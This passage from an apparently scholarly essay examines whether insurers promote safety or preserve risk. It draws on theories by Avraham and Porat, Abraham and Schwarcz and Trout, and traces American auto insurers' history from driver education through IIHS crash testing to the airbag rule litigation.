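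Avraham and Porat answer that few healthy people drop health insurance when its price rises, and that because the law binds all health insurers, no rival can use test results to attract healthy customers. The law had also been in force for over a decade without visible harm to the industry. They admit that fear of a death spiral may have been the real motive, though they consider that fear unfounded, and they think their own explanation is at least as good.

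That seems too generous. The 2008 law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, so the calm in health insurance is weak evidence about those markets. Insurers that opposed the law also had an obvious reason to want the test results, which would have helped them price each customer. Opposing the law did not mean opposing the tests, though some people may avoid a test for fear that an insurer will see the result.

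Insurers' restrictions on BRCA tests fit Avraham and Porat's theory better, but the desire to save money would also explain them. The insurer pays for the test now, and the woman may have moved to another company by the time cancer would have appeared.

### Caution or a wish to preserve risk

Insurers often have good reason to be wary of a new technology, because they cannot price it without claims data and an early mistake can be expensive. A cautious insurer and one protecting its premiums might send a regulator the same letter asking for more tests. Avraham and Porat read insurers' objections to self-driving cars as self-protection, but the text of those objections cannot show which motive the insurers had.

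Insurers' behavior as evidence accumulates is more informative. Caution should fade once an insurer's own claims data show that the technology prevents losses, while an insurer protecting its premiums would keep objecting. Caution should also apply to new products that would bring insurers more business, not just those that would bring less.

It also matters which insurers object to a new device. Mutuals and shareholder-owned companies face the same uncertainty about it, but only shareholder-owned companies have owners who could profit from keeping it out. If shareholder-owned companies that depend on car insurance fought the device while mutuals and more diversified companies accepted it, uncertainty about the risk would be a poor explanation for the opposition.

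The clearest evidence for this view would be insurers giving up money to keep a safer technology out of use. In the example of one million cars, a device that cuts claims by 20% brings the industry $140 million in extra profit before premiums adjust. If insurers knew this and still paid to keep the device off the road, they would be sacrificing a certain gain now for larger premiums later, and caution could not explain that.

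## The view that insurers do little unless conditions are right

Insurers may do little to prevent accidents even if they don't want them to happen. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that when insurers promote safety, they are almost always just undoing some of the moral hazard that insurance created. They call this damage control and object to calling it regulation. They were responding to proposals to require insurance, or otherwise reshape insurance markets, to reduce police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks and harm from AI.

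Suppose an uninsured factory causes an expected $100,000 of harm a year. After it buys liability insurance, it takes less care, and expected harm rises to $150,000. The insurer's inspections then reduce that to $110,000. The inspections prevent $40,000 of harm a year, but the public is still $10,000 a year worse off than if the factory were uninsured. The regulation thesis holds only if the insurer reduces expected harm below $100,000.

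Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce losses. Trout reports that they regard niche insurers, which specialise in one trade, as quite good at it. But they do not count deductibles as a safety tool because, in their view, a customer who pays the first $5,000 of each loss has no insurance for that $5,000. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal, because people do not respond to costs in proportion to their size.

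### Why insurers stop short

Watching customers costs money. In the earlier example of one million cars, each car had expected claims of $700 a year, so an $800 inspection would cost more than it could save in a year. At a chemical plant with expected claims of $2 million, a $20,000 inspection pays for itself if it cuts claims by 1%. Trout heard from people in the industry that policies paying out up to $100 million or more get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He also cites work by Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue, who found that insurers rarely make much effort over small accidents to consumers. Customers are too numerous and varied, and they cannot supply the information an insurer would need.

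Once an insurer has made a customer safer, a rival can also offer that customer a lower price without having paid for the improvement. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 on a safety programme that cuts a customer's expected claims by $30,000 a year. It needs to keep the customer at the old price for 20 months to get its money back, but a one-year policy doesn't guarantee that. The customer may even decide it is now safe enough to go without cover. Some of the benefit also goes to rivals from the start, as with the LoJack transmitters that protect other insurers' cars.

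Abraham and Schwarcz's remaining reason is that the return on prevention is uncertain. The insurer pays for prevention now and saves money only if the customer follows the advice and would otherwise have had an accident. Trout adds that the savings sometimes come too late. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the large lawsuits came decades later, when some of the employers no longer existed and no premium increase could change what they had done. Insurers that give serious safety advice also risk being sued over it.

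### Traffic deaths after insurance became compulsory

The studies of monitored drivers and Michigan fuel tanks compared one kind of cover with another, but the regulation thesis requires a comparison with no cover. Car insurance laws make that comparison possible. Twenty-two American states had made car insurance compulsory by 1975, and 45 had by 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) uses these laws to study what happens when uninsured drivers become insured.

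They used the laws as an instrumental variable, meaning a source of change in insurance that does not depend on how dangerous the roads are. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could mislead, because a rise in deaths may persuade people to buy cover. Their data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, and they controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and crime.

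In their 2003 working paper, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, and that each percentage point reduction led to about 2% more traffic deaths. Insurers in these states were already charging bad drivers more, so the estimate is net of any deaths that this pricing prevented. On balance, insuring the drivers whom the laws pushed into buying coverage increased deaths.

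The result is uncertain. Together the two estimates imply that the laws raised deaths by roughly 5%, but when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change. They explain the discrepancy by arguing that drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully to avoid attention. This does not settle the question, because the 2% estimate already includes any effect the laws had on those drivers. The discrepancy may come partly from the years covered, since figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each law, they lost two thirds of their observations and the 2% effect was no longer statistically significant.

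They also found that no-fault laws, under which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries and victims can sue only in more serious cases, raised deaths by about 6%. Earlier researchers had reached conflicting answers, and Trout finds no conclusive evidence in the wider literature that no-fault laws raise accident rates. *On the Road Again*, a separate comparison of states from 1982 to 2006, supports the broader point about moral hazard because it found that deaths were higher where states had raised the minimum amount of cover.

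Moral hazard on the roads therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate applies to people who bought insurance only because a law required it, and we can infer little from it about the majority who would have bought it anyway. Cohen and Dehejia also stress that insurance compensates victims who would otherwise get little or nothing.

### Insurers that do not supervise

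Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's managers. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith give three reasons to expect these insurers to supervise the companies they cover. Supervision would limit moral hazard. It would also give shareholders something useful for the premium, since they can already spread their risk by owning shares in many companies. Finally, an insurer has its own money at stake, which makes it a more credible supervisor than a consultant.

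Baker and Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) and others in the market, and found no such supervision. According to a summary in Insurance Journal (2007), the insurers neither required nor provided loss prevention, and they let insured companies choose their own lawyers when shareholders sued. Baker and Griffith (2007) cite a survey in which every public company that responded had this cover. Baker and Griffith also found that premiums did not vary with risk, according to *Failed Governance* (2018), a scholar's comment on their later book.

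Baker and Griffith partly attribute the lack of supervision to managers' self-interest. Managers choose the policy, shareholders pay for it, and few managers want a policy that comes with supervision. Baker and Griffith argue that because the insurance does not control moral hazard, it weakens the threat of a lawsuit, which is supposed to keep managers honest. Interviews are good evidence of what insurers did, but they cannot show how much insurance increased misconduct.

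Employment practices insurance pays when workers sue over discrimination, harassment or unfair dismissal. Unlike directors' insurers, the companies that sell it offer plenty of help, including training, model staff handbooks, audits and telephone advice. In *Legal Intermediaries*, Talesh (2015) studied what this help teaches employers. He attended four industry conferences, interviewed 29 people there, and reviewed online seminars, policies and insurers' manuals.

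Speakers typically described the law as vague and lawsuits as close to inevitable, then presented insurance and its services as the answer. One said, "I wouldn't let my daughter run a lemonade stand without EPLI" (employment practices liability insurance). Talesh concluded that the advice could sometimes make workplaces fairer, but at other times only made discrimination claims easier to defend. An employer who documents every complaint has a stronger defense in court even if nobody stops the harassment.

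Talesh also found insurers working around the law. About 25 states forbid insurance for deliberate wrongdoing or for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Many policies avoid this ban with a clause that applies the law of another state where such insurance is legal. This goes beyond neglecting prevention, because it removes a penalty that the employer's state intended it to face. Talesh had no data on how employers behaved afterwards, so he could not say whether discrimination rose or fell. In a later book on cyber insurance, he judged insurers' efforts to improve data security "largely symbolic".

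### Where insurance could improve on having none

Trout tries to explain why insurers do well in some markets and badly in others. He starts with an imaginary firm that knows all its risks, pays for all the harm it causes, and so spends the right amount on safety. Insurance cannot improve on that, so it can reduce harm only where something else already makes firms too careless. Trout therefore looks for the causes of that carelessness before he considers what insurers do.

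The standard example is a firm too poor to pay for the damage it might do, which lawyers call judgment-proof. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 million disaster. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $10 million, so its expected loss is $100,000. A precaution that costs $300,000 a year and halves the risk would cut the expected harm by $500,000 but the firm's expected loss by only $50,000, so the firm will not buy it. If the firm had to carry full insurance, and the insurer could check that the precaution was in place, its premium would fall by at least $500,000, which is more than the precaution costs. The law has to require the insurance, because the firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

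Competition can also make firms careless. Safety research costs a lot at the start and rivals can copy the results, so each firm does too little of it, especially if being first to market matters more. Accurate premiums do not fix this, because a firm that already expects to pay for its accidents faces the same costs and benefits with or without them. Trout thinks insurers help only when they do something firms will not, such as paying for research or refusing to cover anyone who skips a basic precaution. Insurers do not care which of their customers reaches the market first. He expects them to set a minimum level of safety, which may still be well below the best level.

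Overconfidence is a third distortion. People tend to ignore very unlikely disasters, and managers who expect to change jobs in a few years have little reason to plan for them. Insurers estimate such risks for a living, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% probability. But overconfident firms are the least likely to buy insurance, so here too Trout doubts that insurance will help much unless the law requires it.

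### Whether insurers will make the effort

Finding a distortion shows only that insurers could help. Trout then asks who the customers are, what kind of risk they face, what kind of insurer covers them, and how many insurers compete.

Trout expects insurers to put more effort into safety when they have a few large customers than when they have many small ones, for the cost reasons given above. With liability cover, their effort depends largely on whether safety measures or legal manoeuvring is the cheaper way to reduce payouts. If a $50,000 lawyer can save as much as a $200,000 guard rail, the insurer will prefer the lawyer. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

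The size and novelty of the risk matter too. In the pollution research that Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent releases sometimes made pollution worse and at best reduced it slightly, while insurance against large disasters reduced harm. When a risk is new, insurers prefer to sell small policies and learn from the claims what to charge. They cannot do that if a single claim could ruin them, so they tend to leave the market, as many did with terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers that do take on such risks, often after the government steps in, work hard to understand them.

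Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutual insurers. Specialist insurers can also do well, even if shareholders own them. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what its inspectors find. It also has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires, which keeps rivals from benefiting from its work. This fits Trout's theory, but we cannot tell from this case whether specialisation or monopoly explains the insurer's success.

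Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance that found monopoly insurers spent more on prevention than competing ones. In price wars, insurers desperate for customers have less reason to impose demanding conditions.

An insurance monopoly has a drawback under negligence law, where a firm pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. Courts judge this largely by what the rest of the industry does. Suppose one insurer covers ten chemical firms, and one of them installs a new leak detector that cuts its expected claims by $1 million a year. If courts come to treat the detector as normal practice, people harmed by the other nine firms will win cases they would have lost before. If that adds $300,000 to each of the nine firms' expected claims, the insurer saves $1 million but pays $2.7 million more. It would rather nobody had installed the detector, at least until premiums rise or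 the other firms install it too. An insurer that covered only the first firm would save the $1 million without paying the added claims.

Trout concludes that such a monopoly would bring careless firms up to the existing standard but might oppose a higher one. It would be trying to keep claims down, which is the opposite of the motive Avraham and Porat describe. Strict liability would remove the problem, because the other nine firms would owe the same with or without the detector. Trout adds that if the law requires everyone to buy insurance, the insurer need not fear losing customers as the risk falls. He also thinks insurers could profit from standards that rise gradually and predictably, though that is true only if premiums fall more slowly than claims.

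Trout does not estimate how large any of these effects are, so his framework cannot predict the net result when two of them conflict, as when a monopoly has more reason to pay for research but less reason to want a higher standard. It does yield predictions for simpler cases, and most of these agree with Abraham and Schwarcz's objections.

| Condition | What insurers are likely to do | Likely role |
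|---|---|---|
| Customers can pay for the harm they cause and judge the risk well | At best, restore the care that insurance took away | Bystander at best |
| Customers could not pay for the harm, must buy cover, and pay less if they are safer | Make precautions worth buying | Advocate |
| Many small customers, costly to inspect | Set broad price categories and inspect little | Bystander, or obstacle if cover makes customers careless |
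| Rivals can copy safety knowledge | Spend little alone, though they may fund research together | Advocate only if they cooperate |
| Lawyers cut payouts more cheaply than safety does | Teach customers to defend claims | Obstacle |
| Customers own the insurer, or it specialises in their industry | Inspect more and invest in prevention | Advocate |
| The risk is new | Sell limited cover and wait for claims, or exclude possible catastrophes | Bystander |
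| One insurer covers an industry under strict liability | Invest in prevention and keep the savings | Advocate |
| One insurer covers an industry under negligence law | Enforce the current standard and resist a higher one | Advocate for the old standard, obstacle to the new |

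## Auto insurers before the airbag: from driver education to crash tests

In the 1950s American car insurers had millions of small customers and no way to stop rivals from copying what they learned about safety. Trout's framework predicts that such insurers will do little alone but may achieve something together, and car insurers roughly fit that prediction. Until the late 1960s, they mostly left car design to carmakers. Then they jointly paid for an institute that crashed cars and published the results.

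### Blaming the driver

Before the 1960s, most people who worked on road safety believed that drivers caused accidents and that cars were already as safe as manufacturers could make them. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) describes a network of traffic police, driving teachers and groups such as the National Safety Council that called for better roads, stricter enforcement and better-trained drivers. Albaum had been an officer of a car insurer and spent 18 years on the board of IIHS, the crash-testing institute that insurers fund, so he had little reason to play down what insurers did.

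Lindsay Wiley, a professor of health law, writes in *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior* (2014) that auto insurers first joined carmakers in promoting driver education and traffic laws over better vehicle design. Later, injury epidemiologists, who study injuries much as others study diseases, convinced insurers that safer cars would save more lives and money. Wiley cites Matthew Lee, who argued that carmakers had the power to define the problem and used it to blame drivers and roads.

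Doctors and engineers already had evidence that a car's design affected how badly people were hurt in a crash. Hugh DeHaven, who wanted to understand how he had survived a plane crash in the First World War, reported in 1942 that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity. The force is greater when a person stops over a shorter distance. At 30 mph, a person who hits a hard dashboard and stops within 3 centimetres experiences about 300 times the force of gravity. If a belt and a crumpling front end stretch the stop to 60 centimetres, the force is about 15 times gravity.

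In 1952 a report from the Indiana State Police and DeHaven's research project at Cornell linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the car. Most of those killed inside the car died from hitting the doors, steering assembly or windshield. By the end of 1955, the American Medical Association was asking for a national body to regulate how companies built cars.

One insurer, Liberty Mutual, tried to act on this research. Between 1951 and 1961, it paid its chief engineer, Frank Crandell, to design cars whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 mph. His team built two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II. Ralph Nader, later the best-known critic of the car industry, came across the project as a law student. In his foreword to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), he recalls a four-door Chevrolet with seat belts, a padded dashboard,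 a collapsible steering column and stronger door latches.

Carmakers ignored or mocked the prototypes, and according to Albaum, insurers then stayed out of car design for a decade. Liberty Mutual was owned by its policyholders, and Avraham and Porat would expect a mutual like it to take an interest in prevention. But, as with LoJack, most of the savings on claims would have gone to rival insurers, and Liberty Mutual could not make carmakers use the design.

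### An institute that left cars alone

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959. Together they represented more than 500 companies and 80% of the car insurance market, and their cooperation solved the problem of who should pay. But the institute did little about cars at first. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, its original purpose was to support other organisations' highway safety work.

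Meanwhile the number of people killed on American roads rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. Albaum's account of the campaign for a federal safety law includes doctors, senators, government officials and Nader, but no insurers. Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the car industry, in November 1965. Albaum reports that the book contrasted the work of DeHaven and other crash researchers with the support car insurers and others gave to the status quo.

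In September 1966, President Johnson signed a law that required the government to set safety standards for new cars. Both houses of Congress had passed it unanimously, and insurers played no active part in its passage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cites an estimate that federal vehicle standards, most of them issued under this law, saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

In later articles, Nader offers some reasons for insurers' passivity. In *Insurance Companies Shirk Public Duty*, a column from the late 1980s, he argues that insurers usually respond to a known danger by charging more and seldom warn regulators or the public. His main example is Aetna, which insured the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. By his account, Aetna knew the device was dangerous and kept quiet. In *Tapping Into the Vast Safety Potential of “Loss Prevention”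 by the Insurance Industry* (2024), he adds that insurance executives avoid upsetting industries whose companies could become customers.

This may explain some of the insurers' caution in the 1960s, but car insurers had less reason for it than Aetna did. They sold most of their policies to drivers and paid for the damage when a car protected people badly. Carmakers could buy other kinds of insurance from the same companies, but the rising claims came from drivers.

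### Haddon and the second collision

William Haddon was a public health physician in New York who began applying the methods of epidemiology to road injuries in the late 1950s. He adopted the psychologist James Gibson's idea that an injury happens only when some form of energy reaches the body. In a crash, that energy comes mostly from the occupant's own movement. Haddon and a colleague, James Goddard, called the occupant's impact with the inside of the car the "second collision" and argued that engineers could prevent it even when nobody could prevent the crash itself.

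In *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma* (1968), Haddon divided the problem into the periods before, during and after a crash. In each period, a safety measure can change the person, the vehicle or the surroundings.

| | Person | Vehicle | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Training, sobriety, rest | Good brakes and tyres | Longer yellow lights |
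| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Padded interior, stronger doors | Guard rail in front of a tree |
| After the crash | First aid for the injured | Fuel tank that does not leak | Quick access for ambulances |

Driver education belongs in only one of the nine boxes. Haddon did not dismiss it, but he preferred measures that work without anyone's cooperation, and compared them to pasteurising milk. Seat belts worked only if people wore them, and in government observations in the late 1960s, about a fifth of people used the lap belts in their cars. A device that worked automatically could protect the rest, and this reasoning led him towards airbags.

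In 1966 Haddon became the first head of the federal car safety agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He left in February 1969 at the request of the new transportation secretary and became president of IIHS the same year. The institute's board had voted in 1968 to turn it into a research organisation, according to The News Wheel's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*. Haddon kept developing his theory there. In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker call his paper on ten strategies for limiting harm from energy a classic.

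### Crashing cars and publishing the results

Insurers asked the new IIHS to collect data on crashes and repair costs. In 1969 the institute began driving cars into a flat barrier at 5 mph, a speed at which crashes damage cars far more often than they injure people. In March 1971, Haddon told a Senate committee that 1971 models were damaged more in these tests than 1970 models, the New Zealand Press Association reported.

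The 1966 law did not cover this kind of damage. President Johnson's draft had listed reducing property damage among its aims, but Albaum thinks carmakers got it removed. Congress passed a separate law in 1972 that led to federal bumper standards. *Billion Dollar Bumpers*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, credits the law to insurance lobbying and criticizes it for putting the transportation department to work for IIHS.

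The criticism is partly fair, because the standards mainly protected the cars themselves. But a government evaluation, summarised in Indie Auto's *Hemmings highlights late 70s attack against U.S. bumper regulations* (2020), found that the new front bumpers cut the frequency of damage by 28% to 37% and were worth their cost to owners, even counting the extra fuel that heavier cars burned. Rear bumpers cost more than they saved. In 1982 the Reagan administration cut the required test speed from 5 mph to 2.5 mph.

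IIHS later showed how much bumper design could matter. Its front-end test of a 1981 Ford Escort, built under the old standard, caused $86 in damage. Four midsize 2007 models each sustained more than $4,000 in damage in a similar test at 6 mph, Insurance Journal reported. The Escort was smaller and simpler, so the gap overstates the standard's effect.

The bumper campaign is evidence against two pessimistic theories about insurers. Jeroen Hinloopen argued that insurers benefit from expensive repairs, but in this campaign they lobbied to make repairs rarer and cheaper. Avraham and Porat expect insurers to preserve risk when they act together, but in this case insurers acted together to reduce it.

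IIHS also tested for dangers to life. In May 1973, it published the results of rear-end crash tests at 36 to 40 mph. When an AMC Gremlin and a Toyota Corona collided at 39.8 mph, fuel ignited spontaneously. Haddon added that dozens of the transportation department's own studies had already warned about fuel tanks failing in moderate crashes. Naming the cars embarrassed both their makers and the regulator. According to IIHS, its tests led to new federal rules on fuel leaks.

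In 1972 insurers set up a sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), to pool their claims and publish losses for each model of car, because no single insurer had enough claims on every model to do this well. An early HLDI finding was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people assumed that small cars were better at avoiding crashes. Its later research showed that cars with electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, had collision losses 15% to 17% lower. More carmakers then fitted the system, and the government eventually required it.

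Individual insurers could pass this kind of data on to their customers. In early 1982, USAA sent its million policyholders a comparison of 1978–80 models based on government and IIHS data. All 19 of the models with the best records were American, and 13 of the 17 with the worst were Japanese. People in the smallest cars were more than twice as likely to die in single-vehicle crashes as people in full-size cars, so size probably explains much of the difference between the American and Japanese models.

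American carmakers attacked the report although it favoured their cars. In *Insurance Companies Want Safer Autos*, Nader thought the carmakers did not want to compete on safety at all. He praised an "increasingly aroused insurance industry", especially Allstate, State Farm and IIHS, though he still wanted other insurers to join them. This was a large change from his criticism in 1965, but he never extended his praise to the whole industry. Five or six years after the USAA report, he surveyed the charitable foundations of 11 large insurers and found that most of their grants paid for help after an injury and little went to prevention.

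In 1995 IIHS began rating new cars with a crash test that hits part of the front end. At first, about half the models were rated marginal or poor, the two lowest ratings. Nearly all have been rated good since the 2013 model year, and IIHS has added harder tests as carmakers mastered the old ones. IIHS says that manufacturers design cars with its tests in mind because buyers consult the ratings. The improvement fits that explanation, although federal rules and better engineering also made cars safer over the same years. In 2009 IIHS marked 50 years of work by insurers by crashing a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu into a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air. The Malibu's passenger compartment stayed intact and the Bel Air's collapsed, but the crash could not show how much of the difference was due to insurers.

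### Why insurers changed course

Rising costs and the 1966 law are the best-supported explanations for the change. New research made it possible but doesn't explain the timing, since insurers could have read DeHaven's findings in 1942 or the Cornell results in 1952. William Harper, a doctor who had advised insurers and police for 15 years, said in 1952 that it was time to worry about "the causes of injuries" instead of the causes of accidents, but insurers did not rebuild IIHS until 16 years later.

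Wiley's claim that epidemiologists persuaded insurers also has weaker support than it seems. The page she cites from Albaum's history does not mention epidemiologists. Albaum writes there that towards 1970 insurers began to see federal safety rules as a way to slow the rise in premiums, and became less reluctant to challenge carmakers. Haddon's ideas were in print before the 1968 vote and may have influenced it. They at least determined what kind of institute insurers built. Thomas Morrill of State Farm welcomed him by praising "unbiased scientific data", which insurers needed to argue with carmakers in public.

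Rising claims hurt insurers at first because premiums lag behind costs. In the earlier example of one million cars, if claims rise by 10% before insurers can raise their prices, a profit of $50 a car becomes a loss of $20. Higher claims would eventually justify higher premiums, so on Avraham and Porat's view insurers should have been content to wait, but they paid for research and lobbied for rules. Albaum gives no claims figures on that page, but the work insurers chose supports him. Their institute started with repair bills from 5 mph crashes, which it would hardly have done if it were interested only in saving lives.

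The 1966 law gave insurers a regulator they could take their evidence to, with the power to set standards for every new car. Liberty Mutual could only appeal to carmakers, who laughed at its prototypes, while Haddon could take his crash tests to the regulator and to Congress. Because a federal standard cut claims for all insurers at once, it also removed much of the problem of rivals copying safety knowledge. Haddon had gained experience running the federal safety agency before he became the institute's president. Albaum does not say that the law caused the change in insurers' approach, but they could not have seen federal regulation as a way to control premiums before it existed.

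Public pressure may have helped persuade insurers to rebuild IIHS, since Nader had criticised them by name in a widely read book. In a 1966 Gallup poll, two thirds of Americans wanted the federal government to set car safety standards, alone or with the industry. But there is no direct evidence that insurers rebuilt IIHS to answer their critics. The influence of public pressure is clearer two decades later. Nader recounts in *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety* (2023) that after insurers lost a California referendum on premiums in 1988, some executives wanted to look better to their customers and agreed to fund a new road safety lobby.

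## The airbag fight and what insurers stood to gain

In 1969, the year William Haddon took over IIHS, the federal government proposed requiring new cars to protect people who did not wear a seat belt. Insurers spent most of the next two decades trying to win such a rule and then to keep it, and they sued the government over it twice. Scholars still disagree about their reasons.

### Standard 208 and the interlock

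The rule, Standard 208, had required seat belts in new cars since 1967, but too few people wore them. The 1969 proposal would have added passive restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. The airbag was the obvious candidate. According to Albaum, John Hetrick had filed the first patent on one for cars in 1952. Justice Byron White, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), counted about 60 official notices in the dispute that followed.

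The 1970 version of the standard amounted to an airbag requirement, because no other device could meet it. In 1971 the Department of Transportation proposed also accepting automatic belts, which stay fastened to the door and wrap around the occupant as the door closes. In 1972 it required passive protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after 15 August 1975. Until then, carmakers could fit ordinary belts with an "ignition interlock", which stopped the engine from starting until people buckled up.

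Most carmakers chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. "An enormous political backlash ensued," Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw told History.com. In 1974 Congress banned interlock requirements and gave itself the power to veto any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts.

The department postponed the deadline by a year, and in December 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement. He thought passive restraints were feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a large trial instead. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), General Motors agreed to build 300,000 airbag cars and Ford 140,000, while Allstate, Nationwide and Volkswagen's insurance company promised buyers 30% off their medical cover.

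Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary. In 1977 he ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, and the carmakers dropped the trial. This left the government with little experience of airbags. In 1984 NHTSA was still estimating the rate of accidental inflation from a fleet of 12,187 cars, in which it knew of 16 cases.

### Repeal, and a lawsuit by insurers

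The Reagan administration began reconsidering the requirement in February 1981, citing the carmakers' financial difficulties, and repealed it later that year. In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 the carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them that way. The carmakers' choice weakened the case for the rule, and NHTSA concluded that a requirement costing about $1 billion might do very little.

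State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers (NAII) asked a federal appeals court to overturn the repeal, and in 1982 they won. The government and the carmakers took the case to the Supreme Court, where the American Insurance Association and the NAIC filed briefs on the insurers' side. Avraham and Porat suspect the NAIC of helping insurers keep risk high.

Insurers also testified in Congress. In January 1982 a Senate subcommittee considered a bill by Senator John Danforth. The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags in Automobiles* (1982) sets out the bill in full. From the 1984 model year, a carmaker would have received a $300 tax credit for each car it built in the United States with an airbag, and paid a $300 tax on each car it sold without one. Congressional staff estimated that the bill would cost the Treasury $2 billion a year. The witnesses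 included Haddon for IIHS, the presidents of NAII and the insurer USAA, and Nationwide's director of safety. The bill offered insurers fewer injury claims at taxpayers' expense. No such tax or credit became law.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In 1983 the Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained its repeal of the passive restraint rule, which made the repeal "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for striking down an agency's decision. It sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration. The Court also found that NHTSA had good enough reason to suspend the rule while it reconsidered, so the decision did not oblige any carmaker to install anything. Popular accounts often overstate the decision by saying that the Court ordered the government to restore the rule, and Avraham and Porat overstate it by describing it as a unanimous decision in favour of passive restraints.

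All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it did not require airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts would not work. Its explanation for the repeal did not discuss that option. The justices also agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it rejected automatic belts that people could not detach.

The justices split five to four over detachable belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia on belt use. A person has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. People who wore belts only some of the time might therefore wear automatic ones much more often. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, found NHTSA's doubts about this reasonable. He added that NHTSA could still repeal the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation, and that a new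 president's different priorities were a legitimate reason to reassess the costs and benefits.

The insurers had won a second chance for the rule. That mattered, because without their lawsuit the repeal would probably have stood.

### A rule that belt laws could cancel

NHTSA received more than 7,800 comments when it reconsidered. IIHS argued that official figures missed many injuries, and submitted a study of Ohio hospitals suggesting that the government should multiply its count of non-fatal injuries by 1.4. A higher count would have raised the estimated benefit of every restraint, but NHTSA preferred a national survey that gave a smaller correction.

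In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints. According to the Justice Department's 1987 *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, each carmaker had to put them in 10% of its cars from September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all of them from September 1989. Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts, but during the phase-in a car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars.

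The rule's passive restraint requirement would lapse nationwide if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable laws by April 1989 requiring people to wear seat belts.

State Farm, Nationwide, the American Insurance Association and the NAIC all went back to court in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole*. The insurers challenged only the escape clause. New York State also argued that Dole should have required airbags, belts that could not be detached, or both. In 1986 the court refused to rule on the escape clause because too few states had passed qualifying laws, and it rejected New York's argument.

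The clause gave carmakers a strong reason to promote belt laws. Traffic Safety Now, a lobbying group they funded, had spent $93 million on the campaign by 1992, according to a commentary from FEE, a libertarian foundation. By March 1987 belt laws covered about 70% of the population, which would have been enough to cancel the rule if all the laws had qualified, but many did not. The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) gives the example of Missouri, where the fine was $5 and police could not stop a driver for not wearing a belt.

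*The Air Bag/Seat Belt Controversy* (Kneuper and Yandle, 1996) found that economic interests explained states' votes on these laws better than people's desire to express support for a popular cause such as car safety did.

The clause never took effect, and passive restraints became compulsory in all new cars in 1989.

### Airbags overtake the rule

By then some carmakers were fitting airbags by choice. The federal government had ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags for its fleet, and Ford was the only company to bid. Travelers, Allstate, State Farm and USAA bought Tempos too, partly to protect their employees and partly to create demand for airbags. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver airbags standard on six models, though its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had long opposed them. By 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one airbag.

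In 1991 Congress ended the choice between airbags and belts. The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. Airbags were already spreading in the market when the law passed.

Albaum credits buyers with that shift. He writes that airbags beat automatic belts because customers believed they were safer, and that carmakers came round once they saw that driver airbags sold cars. His history is not a neutral source on the insurers' role, because IIHS supported the work and shares its copyright. Albaum himself makes no claim to neutrality, though he says the institute never tried to steer his conclusions. On buyers' preferences, however, he credits the market more than the insurers, and Chrysler's change of mind supports his account.

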